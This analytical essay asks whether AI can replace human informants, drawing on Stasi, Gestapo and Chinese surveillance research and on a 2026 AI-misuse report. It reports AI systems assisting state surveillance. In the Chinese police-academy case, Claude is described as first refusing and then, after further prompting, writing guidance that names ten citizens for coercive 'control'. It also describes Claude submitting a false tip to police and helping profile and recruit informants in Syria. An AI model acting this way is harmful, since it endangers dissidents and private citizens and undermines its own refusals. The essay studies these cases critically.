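It is unclear how many people refused. A refusal rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because officers picked people they expected to agree. Harrison cites the historian John Schmeidel's explanation for this, which is that failed recruitments damaged a Stasi officer's career. In the years before the Wall was built, some people fled to West Germany soon after the Stasi approached them. The Stasi noticed and told its officers to stop pressuring candidates to the point where they felt trapped.

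Once recruited, relatively few informants chose to leave. Of 2,431 informant files that the Stasi closed in the Rostock area between January 1987 and October 1989, only 16 per cent ended on the informant's initiative. Usually the Stasi had decided that the person was unsuitable, too old or ill, or no longer useful. One new recruit who changed his mind insisted on burning his pledge himself and left satisfied, although the Stasi had kept a copy.

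### Denouncing without being asked

Private quarrels play a much larger part in the research on denouncers.

The historian Robert Gellately showed in *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990) how heavily Nazi Germany's secret police relied on denouncers. In surviving Gestapo case files from Würzburg, he found that more than half the cases about forbidden contact with Jews had begun with a report from the public. Some denouncers believed in Nazi racial policy, but many others used it against a neighbour, a business rival or a spouse. The Gestapo could use insincere reports as long as they gave it something to investigate.

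In *Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019), the sociologist Patrick Bergemann compares Nazi Germany with the Spanish Inquisition and with Russia under the early Romanov tsars. He finds that people denounced others to protect themselves or to gain something when authorities threatened them or rewarded them for reporting. Without such threats or rewards, people often acted on personal grudges. In his account, loyalty to the regime played a small role in both situations.

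This seems to clash with Müller-Enbergs's finding that conviction was the leading motive. Selection explains part of the difference. The Stasi was wary of volunteers, so it searched for people it could persuade and spent years telling them that their work was honourable, while anybody with a grudge could write to the Gestapo. The evidence also differs. Gestapo files often show the quarrel behind a report because officers investigated the accusation, whereas a Stasi handler might never ask whether a loyal informant also disliked his boss.

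### Which motives need a state that asks?

Many of these motives led people to inform only after an officer approached them. "Stephana" would not have informed without an interrogation, and "Wolfgang" informed because he did not refuse when asked. Prisoners hoping for early release and people who kept informing because they liked their handler also depended on contact with an officer. If a state stopped recruiting such people because it no longer wanted their reports, most of those reports would stop.

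Grudges, jealousy and rivalry lead people to inform wherever the authorities are prepared to act on reports, even if no officer has gone looking for informants. A government could have all the information it needed and still receive letters from people who wanted a neighbour arrested.

It is harder to tell how much conviction mattered. Most of Hempel's informants said their work was necessary, but they said so after the Stasi had chosen and instructed them. "Ruta", who volunteered out of conviction, was a rarity according to Harrison. Belief in the state seems to have made people willing to inform when asked much more often than it led them to volunteer.

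## Which parts of an informant's work can AI already do?

Secret police needed so many informants partly because eavesdropping took so much work. The Stasi could hide a microphone in a flat without anyone's cooperation, but someone then had to listen to the recordings.

*AI and Spying*, a 2025 law journal article by Schneier, bases its argument on this cost. Schneier calls it surveillance when a private detective reports where a target went, whom they met and what they bought, and spying when the detective reports what the target said. Phones, bank cards and apps made surveillance cheap because they record movements and contacts anyway, but spying stayed expensive because a person still had to listen to each conversation and make sense of it.

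Schneier argues that AI removes this cost, because language models can summarise and sort conversations, and as many copies can run as the available computers allow. Police could then search speech the way they already search number plates. They could look for people who plan to attend a protest, or identify someone's closest friends by whom that person tells secrets to. If the state stored everyone's conversations, police could also search years of remarks a person made before there was any reason to suspect them.

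This is convincing about listening, but informants also take part in conversations. A hidden microphone picks up what people would have said anyway, whereas an informant can ask the next question and often hears something only because the speaker chose to tell that particular person. Even if AI made listening almost free, the state could still lack people whom others want to confide in.

### What state agencies have used AI for

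Intelligence agencies rarely describe their methods, so evidence is scarce. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year asking how British agencies use AI. In *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, it still had to infer most of the answer from directors' speeches, police practice and what agencies do in other countries.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), by the AI company Anthropic. It covers surveillance operations that the company found on its service between January and July. Anthropic banned the accounts, which had used its Claude models. The company sees only what happens on its service and selected its most notable cases, so they show what AI can do for a security agency but not how common such use is.

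In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice traffic. Officers can get a dossier on any phone number without providing a court order. The platform can also recognise a speaker who has changed SIM cards and infer secret meetings, much as Schneier imagined in 2023.

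Anthropic saw the design and programming work and inferred that the subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako. The finished platform runs on local computers with other AI models, so the ban did not stop it. Anthropic cannot directly see how well the platform works or whose numbers officers have looked up.

In the second case, Anthropic's overview describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office, producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Anthropic is more cautious in the case study itself. It observed one operator running four streams of work at once and producing Chinese-language dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong. It concluded that this was "likely" a religious affairs intelligence desk, partly because the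 targets matched the priorities of the Chinese bodies responsible for religion. The case study gives no earlier staff numbers, so there is better evidence for the dossiers than for the claim that one office replaced many teams.

In Iran, two linked units used 16 Claude accounts. Anthropic is highly confident that the units were associated with the country's paramilitary and domestic security bodies. It observed one unit analyse 155,216 tweets and name 39 accounts belonging to the opposition and the diaspora. By its own count, that unit profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. Anthropic also found that both units fed data into a shared case system, in which a person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts and had a tab marked "action". It does not say whether the 39 accounts were well chosen or what happened to their owners.

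These cases support Schneier's argument, but AI mostly took over the jobs of engineers and analysts. The Malian consultant did not need a team of programmers, and the Chinese operator and the Iranian unit did not need large teams to read, translate and summarise. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, similarly describes governments as "automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus" and says that AI makes spying cheaper without fundamentally changing whom they target. In all three cases the data was phone traffic or information that the operators could collect online, and nobody had to win a target's confidence to get it.

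Some informants' reports were of this kind too. "Shenja", for example, reported on the mood among history students. Students now post much of what they think, and Chinese police units already use language models to write daily reports on online opinion. AI can do this part of an informant's work when people write down what they think. But the Stasi had many informants who could report on the general mood and few who were close to its opponents, so AI may be replacing the informants a secret police force needs least.

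### AI personas

An AI persona would have to do what those few informants did and gain people's confidence.

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that had been used to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political leaning. Anthropic believes the user was S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, an apparently Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, or somebody working for it. The user also had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people, some loyal to the Iranian government and some opposed to it. Anthropic counted more than 255 synthetic accounts. It thinks the user was stockpiling them for later, and it did not conclude that anyone had used them.

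Their purpose is also an inference. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories found, in leaked Colombian military files, an S2T brochure advertising fake accounts that could enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Anthropic suggests that the posts it saw might have served to make such accounts believable, but it could not confirm the later steps. The case shows that a company can invent 255 people cheaply, but not that any real person would have confided in one of them.

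Police in the United States have paid for personas of this kind. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, published in 2025, reported that departments near the Mexican border were spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. The company offers personas that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. The suspects could be drug or human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and political activists. According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, Overwatch scans open social media for possible suspects, then takes on roles including a 14-year-old boy, a pimp and an escort.

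By the summer of 2024 Overwatch had led to no known arrests, a poor result for a product meant to catch traffickers. Arrests are a weaker measure of how well it worked on protesters, because police can collect information on activists without arresting them. Such products were still on the market in August 2026, when Here & Now's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) reported on a company offering AI personas to departments across the country.

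One police operation with an invented person did end in an arrest. Cole (2026), in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child*, reports that a school maintenance worker tried to meet "Caleb", whom he believed to be a 15-year-old boy. Caleb's picture came from an AI image generator. But an officer wrote Caleb's messages over several days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police AI Teen Photo Sting, Clearview, Flock* (2026), which summarises Cole's account of the police affidavit. So it was the officer who gained the suspect's confidence. AI was more useful for identifying the suspect, because the officer ran pictures of his face through the face recognition service Clearview AI.

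The closest thing to a working AI informant in Anthropic's report was an operation that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group rather than a state. Its operators had an AI agent pose as a real activist on the messaging service Telegram, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from the conversations and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

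So an AI persona can talk about politics without being detected, even with people who know the activist it is imitating. Anthropic does not report whether the contacts revealed anything they would have kept from a stranger. The agent did not have to earn their trust, because the activist had already done so. The KGB similarly recruited young people in Lithuania whose friends already trusted them. A police force that had seized an activist's phone could try the same thing with AI, without having to recruit anybody.

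Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines a harder task, in which the FBI runs hundreds of personas in American cities, lets them build posting histories over several months, and uses them to enter the Signal and Telegram groups where people organise protests. Ball presents this as hypothetical but argues that the technology already exists. The claim is plausible for large groups, where members admit strangers after a short exchange of messages, but less plausible for a group of eight friends, who would want to know where the newcomer came from.

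The small number of known successes is weak evidence that personas fail, because an agency with a successful one would keep it secret. Outsiders learned of the imitated activist only because his imitators used a company that publishes such cases. Most of the fake accounts that Anthropic describes had an easier job than winning someone's trust. About a thousand of them in Malaysia, for example, inflated the view counts on politicians' posts.

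### Chat assistants

People tell chat assistants about their illnesses, marriages and quarrels because they want help, so the assistants don't need to pretend to be anyone. The company that runs an assistant can read what people write to it.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains when the company reports ChatGPT users to the police. Automated systems scan conversations for signs of violence and other breaches of its rules. Trained staff then read the flagged conversations in context, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. When users may harm themselves, it instead directs them to crisis services and people they trust.

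Governments can also ask AI companies for users' conversations. Under its policy on such requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American authorities the content of chats, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. It normally tells users before handing over their data, unless the law forbids it. A foreign request must be consistent with American law and international human rights norms, or go through a legal assistance treaty or a similar channel. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about the misuse it finds with authorities where appropriate.

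Police have already arrested people because of such reports. In May 2026 they arrested a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the case, OpenAI's systems flagged the chats, its staff reviewed them, and the company informed the FBI, which passed them to the local sheriff. Detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

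In September, police in Brazil arrested a man who had talked to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, according to Küstür's *ChatGPT mesajları sonrası OpenAI FBI’ı devreye soktu* (2026). OpenAI made more than 200 reports to police between July and September 2026 but gave no breakdown of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one report per million users, or fewer.

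OpenAI's best-known case of deciding whether to report a user began in June 2025, when its systems flagged an account whose owner had described scenarios of gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the same account. After police named the killer, OpenAI also discovered that the killer had opened a second account.

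All three cases concern violence rather than political dissent. But software that scans conversations for plans to shoot people could also scan them for plans to hold a demonstration. Company policy or the law may prevent this, but a government that controls the companies could change both. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom Ball interviewed, says language models "could just as easily be snitches as well".

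Even then, a chat assistant would be an unusual informant. Users mostly reveal information about themselves, although someone who asks for help with a leaflet may mention who will print it. A handler can send an informant back to a suspect with another question, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had only what users had already typed. People also confide in an assistant only while they think it is safe. 虎嗅网 raises the concern that people who need help will censor themselves once they know that a company may call the police.

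An AI model can make the equivalent of a denunciation. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a false tip through a form on a police website for information about unsolved murders. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives.

### A detector that is right 99 per cent of the time

Suppose that a country has 10 million inhabitants, of whom 1,000 organise protests. The secret police have software that reads everybody's messages and decides who is an organiser. It is right about 99 per cent of the organisers and about 99 per cent of everyone else. (All these numbers are invented.)

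The software flags 990 of the 1,000 organisers, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,999,000 people, which is 99,990. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 100,980 names on the police's list belong to organisers, because organisers are so rare that even a small error rate among everybody else produces far more names.

The obvious remedy is a second check on everyone on the list. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it keeps 99 per cent of the 990 organisers, or about 980, and 1 per cent of the 99,990 others, or about 1,000. Almost half the remaining names are then those of organisers.

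This depends heavily on the checks being independent, meaning that a person wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to be wrongly flagged by the second. Two programs that read the same messages will rarely meet this condition, because both can mistake the same joke for a serious statement. Checks that use different data may not be independent either. For example, a sociologist who studies protest movements writes about demonstrations, phones organisers and attends marches, so her messages, contacts and movements could each get her wrongly flagged.

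Suppose instead that the second check is just as accurate overall, but half of its mistakes are about the same people the first check got wrong. About 50,000 innocent people then stay on the list.

| Checks | Organisers on the list | Others on the list | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | about 980 | about 1,000 | 49% |
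| Two, with half their mistakes in common | about 985 | about 50,000 | 2% |

The Tumbler Ridge case shows how little a repeated check can add. A dozen people read the posts after the software flagged them, but they were all reading the same posts. In Florida, by contrast, the detectives could compare the chats with the messages the woman had received.

A human source can supply that separate evidence. Any of the sociologist's colleagues knows what she does for a living. Informants also make mistakes, but for other reasons. They may dislike the person, want to please the handler, or make something up because they have nothing to report. Since these errors have little to do with the software's, an informant's report can rule out many of its false alarms. This works only if the handler doesn't reveal what the software found. An informant who hears that a neighbour is under suspicion may start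 to see ordinary behaviour as suspicious, and then the two checks are no longer independent.

The police may also have too few informants. At the Stasi's density of one informant for every 90 people, the invented country would have about 111,000, or roughly one for each name on the first list. But only about 2 per cent of the Stasi's informants worked close to suspected enemies, which here would be some 2,200 people. They might cope with a list of 1,980 names, if they happened to know the right people, but they could not cope with 100,000. Software therefore makes existing informants more useful if it produces a short list, but gives them more work than they can do if the list is long.

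A real detector could do much worse than this one. Anthropic gives no measured error rate for the Chinese, Iranian or S2T analyses. In the S2T case, Claude attached a confidence rating to each judgement about a person's politics, but those ratings don't show how accurate the judgements are unless someone checks them against people's actual politics.

The software would probably miss the most careful organisers, who never put their plans in a message. They may be the people the police most want to find.

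### What remains out of reach

Careful people talk where there are no devices, for instance in a kitchen after leaving their phones at home. Phone records may still suggest that they met, but to learn what they said, the police need a microphone in the kitchen or a person at the table.

Placing a microphone near people may become easier. Schneier on Security points out that voice assistants in people's homes are already listening all the time, but their makers don't save the conversations yet. If they began to, or if a government made them, much of what people say at home would become searchable. People could still avoid being recorded by talking away from devices, but each new device with a microphone makes it harder to find a place to do so.

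Intentions are difficult in a different way, because even a complete record of what someone said may not show what they intend. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers partly because automated systems may flag a conversation "without fully capturing intent or nuance", but human reviewers have the same trouble with a written record. 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that the man in Florida told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, and that his lawyer later said he owned none. Informants misjudge people too, but one who sees a suspect every week can find out whether the talk leads to anything, for instance by offering to help and seeing whether the suspect accepts.

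AI also can't attend a meeting in person. It can spread a rumour about an activist online, but it can't look round her flat, notice who avoids whom at a party, or carry a bundle of leaflets and see where they go. Even Caleb, a persona played by an officer, could last only until the suspect set out to meet him. A group could keep out every AI persona by admitting only people whom a member has met in person, though it would grow more slowly. This rule would not have kept out a human informant like "Erika", who informed on the Monday Circle in Weimar.

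## Why does China keep millions of informants alongside its cameras and software?

China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, according to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025). Its police can recognise faces, track phones and read what people post. If AI surveillance made informants unnecessary, their numbers should be falling in China first. Yet by Minxin Pei's estimate, local party and government bodies have as many as 15 or 16 million informants, and the police have others of their own.

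China has millions of informants partly because they came before the technology. Pei told WBUR that the Communist Party began building its network when it took power in 1949, but has had advanced surveillance technology for only about fifteen years. In the 1980s local police had no cameras to photograph crime scenes. The state was poor, but it had a well-organised party and plenty of people, so it relied on informants. This history does not explain why the network survived once the state could afford cameras.

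### Pei's argument

Minxin Pei's 2024 book *The Sentinel State* starts from the small size of China's political police, which is possible because other bodies do much of the watching. Pei calls this "distributed surveillance" in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). Ordinary police, neighbourhood committees, universities and state-owned companies each watch the people within their reach. The Party's political-legal committees, which exist at every level of the state, coordinate them. The political police concentrate on intelligence and on threats to stability, and a policing textbook that China Leadership Monitor cites lists recruiting informants among their main tasks.

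The cameras also have several owners. Pei told Kuo that the police run a programme called Skynet in the cities, while political-legal committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes, which also covers the countryside. Companies and housing estates pay for parts of Sharp Eyes.

The system concentrates on people the authorities already consider a risk. The police keep a list of "Key Populations". The political-legal committees probably keep a second list, of "Key Individuals", which includes people who repeatedly petition the government, followers of banned religious groups, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. Pei estimates from local figures that the two lists hold between 7.3 and 12.7 million names, slightly under 1 per cent of the population.

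Keeping track of these people takes a lot of physical work, such as checking that a petitioner is at home. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the National People's Congress, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Pei concludes that the system depends mainly on labour and organisation, and that technology has greatly strengthened the system without replacing either.

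But much of this labour is guarding rather than informing. Five people posted outside a petitioner's flat, for example, are guards whom the neighbours can see. A state could need many guards and very few informants, so Pei's argument about labour doesn't settle whether China still needs its informants, which depends on what they provide.

### What the informants deliver

Pei thinks most of these informants deliver nothing because they agree to avoid the risk of refusing, but dislike spying. For example, a taxi driver who has to renew a licence every year will agree to inform when an official asks, and then report nothing about the neighbours.

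Local governments' reports sort the information that informants deliver into three kinds. About 3 per cent is "enemy intelligence" on dissidents, religious groups and suspected terrorists. Another 20 to 30 per cent concerns reactions to policies, leaders and major events, and about 70 per cent covers social matters such as house prices and unemployment. At an average of 0.4 pieces of information per informant, this gives one piece of enemy intelligence for every 83 informants. That figure counts pieces by subject, so it doesn't show how many were true or led to anything.

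Pei points out that the other 97 per cent is useful because the party wants to notice discontent early. But AI could most easily take over this part, like the Stasi informants' reports on the general mood. If China's leaders cared only about the information, they could probably do without most of these informants.

The police's own informants seem to do harder work. Pei told Cheung in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024) that his knowledge of their tasks comes from a single police gazette from Shaanxi province. About 10 per cent of these informants infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Another 40 per cent watched places such as railway stations, libraries and shopping malls, and the remaining 50 per cent told their handlers what they had been hearing. Cameras can do much of the watching in a railway station, but they can't infiltrate an underground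 church.

### Blind spots in the cameras and in the evidence

Pei notes that a mask or a hat makes it hard for cameras to recognise a face, and that foil around a phone stops the police from tracking it. Informants are harder to avoid, because people don't know which of their colleagues is one.

The mask example is weaker than it looks, because a person has to evade every sensor to stay hidden. Many of the people who protested against the Covid lockdowns in 2022 covered their faces but brought their phones, and by Pei's own account the police used location data to find and visit them. Pei also says that the system watches known threats and can't foresee new ones, which is why protesters who were on no list caught the government unprepared. But informants share that weakness, so it gives the state no particular reason to prefer them to cameras.

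Pei's sources also contain much more about people than about machines. China's central surveillance data is secret, so he spent six years going through local yearbooks, in which most of the country's nearly 3,000 county-level governments describe their achievements. The publisher's description of the book also lists police gazettes, leaked documents and interviews with exiled dissidents. Officials write the yearbooks partly to impress their superiors, and the example of Poland's secret police shows how easily informant numbers grow when superiors reward high counts. The state probably devoted an unusual amount of labour to the dissidents who are now in exile.

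Pei concedes that outsiders know what equipment China has bought but little about how it works or how officials combine it with human surveillance. He can therefore show that labour matters a great deal, but not really that it matters more than technology, because he could measure only the labour.

### Covert agents and intentions

Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, also found, from different documents, that China still relies on informants. *Dictatorship and information* (Dimitrov, 2023) compares China with communist Bulgaria, whose party and secret police archives are now open. Dimitrov collected similar material on China from libraries there and in the United States and Hong Kong. The book covers the police's covert agents, or *teqing*, and the arrival of AI policing.

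In a 2023 interview for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Dimitrov said that China had more secret police informants than East Germany, and still did despite all its surveillance technology. He was disputing the common belief that East Germany had the densest informant network of any country. He said China still needs informants because information from cameras and social media is "not sufficiently granular". It often doesn't show whether somebody intends to act against the state, so the government needs other people to interpret it. Communist secret police had the same trouble with jokes. East Germany systematically collected jokes about the regime, but officials didn't know what to do with them, because a person who tells one may simply like jokes.

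Dimitrov said this in March 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT. Language models have since become much better at interpreting jokes, but they still don't have what a colleague knows about the person telling the joke.

Dimitrov also found that neither Bulgaria nor China managed to recruit enough informants among ethnic minorities. Both turned to repression and forced assimilation instead.

### Xinjiang: from an alert to a home visit

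About 13 million Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people live in Xinjiang, in north-western China. After late 2016, the authorities detained up to a million of them in "political education" camps. The Xinjiang authorities also combined software and human surveillance more closely than authorities elsewhere in China.

Police in Xinjiang use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers records from cameras, checkpoints, phones and identity cards. Officials send and receive information through an app. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app from November 2017 and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they could see which questions officials had to answer but not the central system or anyone's data.

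The platform alerts a local official when a person's records differ from what the authorities consider normal, for example because the person used an unusual amount of electricity, drove someone else's car, or left their home district without permission. The alert includes details such as the person's address, identity number and phone number. The official questions the person or their relatives and may check a phone for "suspicious" software such as WhatsApp. The official then fills in a form, which includes a judgement on whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. The platform adds the answers to the person's record.

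Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform appeared to run on simple "if a, then b" rules. Such rules can produce an enormous number of alerts, and someone has to follow up each one. Xinjiang had the people to do this. From 2014 it sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit residents regularly, and from 2016 it required officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. One official described colleagues whose eyes were red from the work. The app scored officials on how well they did their tasks, and those from ethnic minorities risked detention if they seemed disloyal.

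The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) follows one alert through a leaked police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital. The platform had ordered an investigation of a group called "Travelers" on the messaging service WeChat, where the relative of an alleged extremist had found an offer of free travel. The group had over 200 members from ethnic minorities, many of them relatives of prisoners. Police in one precinct picked up a Uyghur man who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that they did not suspect him of anything, but they still confiscated his phone, arranged for a trusted official to visit his household regularly, and entered a record about him in the system. Their notes suggest the real reason was his sister's religious activity five months earlier.

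Home visits sometimes provided the separate evidence needed to clear someone after a false alarm. Police investigated one young woman because a school friend had gone to study at Stanford University, then cleared her. But this works only if officials can safely report that a person is harmless, and in Xinjiang they had good reason to fear looking lenient.

Informants also gave the police information, and the authorities gave them detailed guidance on what to report. One app appears to have let citizens report on each other. The database also shows the police trying to weed out "filler" tips, which officers and citizens submitted to raise their tip counts. In one week in the Qidaowan area, which has about 30,000 residents, police searched 2,057 people's phones and ran face recognition on 935 people. They found no suspects but still sent in 237 intelligence reports.

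Later research gives little reason to think that the software picked out dangerous people. Human Rights Watch's *Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) compared files from phones in Ürümqi with a police master list and found matches on the phones of about 1,400 residents. Of the matching files, 57 per cent appeared to be common Islamic religious material, including readings from the Quran. The Strategist's *Exposing the Chinese government's oppression of Xinjiang's Uyghurs* (2021) reports that the party's political-legal commission in Ürümqi sent "micro clues" to neighbourhood committees as well as the police. An unexpected visitor or a phone call from abroad was enough to trigger a clue.

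More automation did not obviously reduce the work. The anthropologist Darren Byler, who examined the leaked files for The Intercept, saw signs that the use of machine learning was growing, especially in face recognition. Documents from 2018 and 2019 also show the number of alerts rising, and one precinct received 40 in 2018. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, a Global Issues interview from March 2026, still lists informants among the platform's sources, along with cameras and phone scanners.

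In Xinjiang, AI surveillance complemented human labour, but many of the people involved were officials who visited homes openly. They partly made up for the shortage of Uyghur informants that Dimitrov describes. There is no evidence that families could refuse these visits, so the officials did not need anyone's trust to get inside. They could see who lived there and whether the family owned prayer mats, but they were much less likely than a trusted friend to hear what the family really thought.

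### Grid workers

Elsewhere in China, grid attendants do a milder version of this work. Beijing began dividing neighbourhoods into small grids in 2004, and on paper the country now has more than a million of them, most with about 1,000 residents. An attendant patrols the grid and reports anything from a broken manhole cover to a dispute between neighbours. Residents can know who the attendants are, so attendants are not informants in the usual sense. In one county in Hubei province, however, informants also serve as assistant attendants.

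Pei, in *Grid Management*, collected the staffing figures that provinces published around 2020.

| Province | Grids | Attendants | Attendants per grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | 120,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 |
| Zhejiang | 61,000 | 330,000 | 5.4 |
| Hebei | nearly 100,000 | 123,000 | 1.2 |
| Guangdong | 140,000 | over 170,000 | 1.2 |
| Shandong | 168,000 | 275,000 | 1.6 |

These five provinces have about a third of China's population and together claim roughly 1.2 million attendants, but *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* puts the national total at up to 1.4 million when fully staffed. The provinces are probably counting many part-timers.

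Pei is sceptical of the figures too. In Dazhou, a city in Sichuan, only 3 per cent of attendants were paid full-timers, and a district of Suzhou seems only to have given its auxiliary security staff a new title. Mittelstaedt (2021) likewise argues in *The grid management system in contemporary China* that the grids extend existing local government. The figures therefore don't show that China hired a million new watchers while it was installing cameras.

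The job is demanding where local governments take the grids seriously. In 2019 a township in Ningxia told attendants to visit at least ten households a week, report at least one incident a week, and call on "key petitioners" every day. It threatened to penalize attendants whose poor work led to a collective petition or protest. The weekly quota for incidents also encourages attendants to report trivial ones. In one Shanghai district, attendants wear wristbands that record their movements on patrol, so supervisors can use technology to check on staff as well as residents.

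### What language models have changed

Pei's book came out in early 2024, but most of his evidence predates capable language models, so it could be a poor guide to what China needs now.

Valentin Weber, a researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations, gives the best reasons to think so. Language models, especially those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, for example, and suggest where to send patrols. In March 2025 the technology company Lenovo introduced a system in which one AI agent directs others and can carry out decisions as well as recommend them. Lenovo chose the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang as the first places to try it. Police in one Hangzhou district have introduced a humanoid robot, and Weber expects such machines to take over more of the physical work that, in Pei's account, still requires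 people.

Weber also challenges Pei's point about organisation. China's leaders have long used rival agencies to check each other, partly because local officials hide bad news. If the leaders can watch the streets directly from a command centre in Beijing, they depend less on those officials' reports. That could eventually remove one reason for keeping so many separate sources, including informants.

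But Weber agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, and notes that robots do not yet check on key individuals in person. Weber's examples mostly concern police officers, patrols and data analysts, and none shows an AI system getting a dissident's friends to talk.

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives evidence of how Chinese security offices use language models. It describes three linked operations devoted to "stability maintenance", the Communist Party's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One user, who Anthropic believes belonged to a city's cyber police, had Claude collect material through a web browser, query a government surveillance database, and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents for supervisors.

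The second operation involved a student at a police academy. Claude refused to produce a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The measures included intercepting petitioners, summoning people for coercive talks, and closely monitoring their movements and communications.

In the third case, a local state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and organisations abroad. It then wrote up the procedure as a manual for the rest of the bureau, including a prompt that told the model to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. This suggests routine use rather than one officer's experiment.

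AI again did an analyst's job in all three. A related operation, which Anthropic attributes with medium confidence to a government contractor, processed 15 to just over 30 foreign news articles a day, which one or two analysts could have read. The list of ten citizens would also have created work for other people. If local officials assigned each citizen one of the five-person teams Pei describes, they would need fifty people.

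### Are there fewer informants yet?

Nothing published so far shows whether the number of Chinese informants has fallen or stayed the same, because nobody has counted them before and after language models arrived. Dimitrov's remark dates from 2023, and the 2026 interview mentions informants in Xinjiang but gives no number. The best test would be to compare newer yearbooks with older ones from the same counties.

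Local governments would save little money by cutting informants, since most of those Pei counts are unpaid. These governments cover about 85 per cent of China's domestic security spending, and Pei expects those short of money to cut technology first, because cameras need constant cleaning and upgrading. But he also thinks a weak economy would force the state to pay informants more. Cheap language models might then be an attractive replacement, at least for informants who only report on the public mood.

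A fall in the number of informants would be hard to interpret. If 60 per cent of 15 million informants report nothing, officials could strike nine million names off their lists without losing any information. They could also keep every name while software took over the work of those who do report. A fall in the number of reports from informants would be better evidence that software is replacing them.

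Officials may want to keep even the informants who never report anything. Pei argues that knowing there are many informants makes people more careful and less trusting of each other, which makes protest harder to organise. An idle informant can contribute to this as much as a diligent one, because the neighbours can't tell them apart.

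## Does AI make informants easier to recruit and their reports easier to use?

AI could complement informants by helping handlers find and recruit them, making it easier for them to report, and helping analysts process their reports.

### A recruitment operation in Syria

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how an operator used a language model to try to recruit informants. The operator worked in Chinese, spoke no Arabic, and wanted information about Uyghur fighters who had recently joined Syria's new army. The Chinese government considers their units terrorist groups.

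The operator first copied conversations in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured records in Chinese, matched people's identities across platforms and mapped their connections, though it did not take part in the copying. It also profiled people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. The operator singled out those with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that using relatives as leverage works only with the help of China's domestic security services.

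Claude then scored candidates by how approachable they seemed and drafted messages in Syrian dialect. For several days the operator wrote to people thought to have access to the Uyghur units and offered to pay for reports on the units. Claude translated the replies live and advised the operator during the conversations. It also played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the operator's messages for dialect, military vocabulary and likely effect on the recipient. It then wrote up the results in a format that Anthropic suspects was meant for a case officer, who would have become the handler. Claude refused several other requests, including some for covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas.

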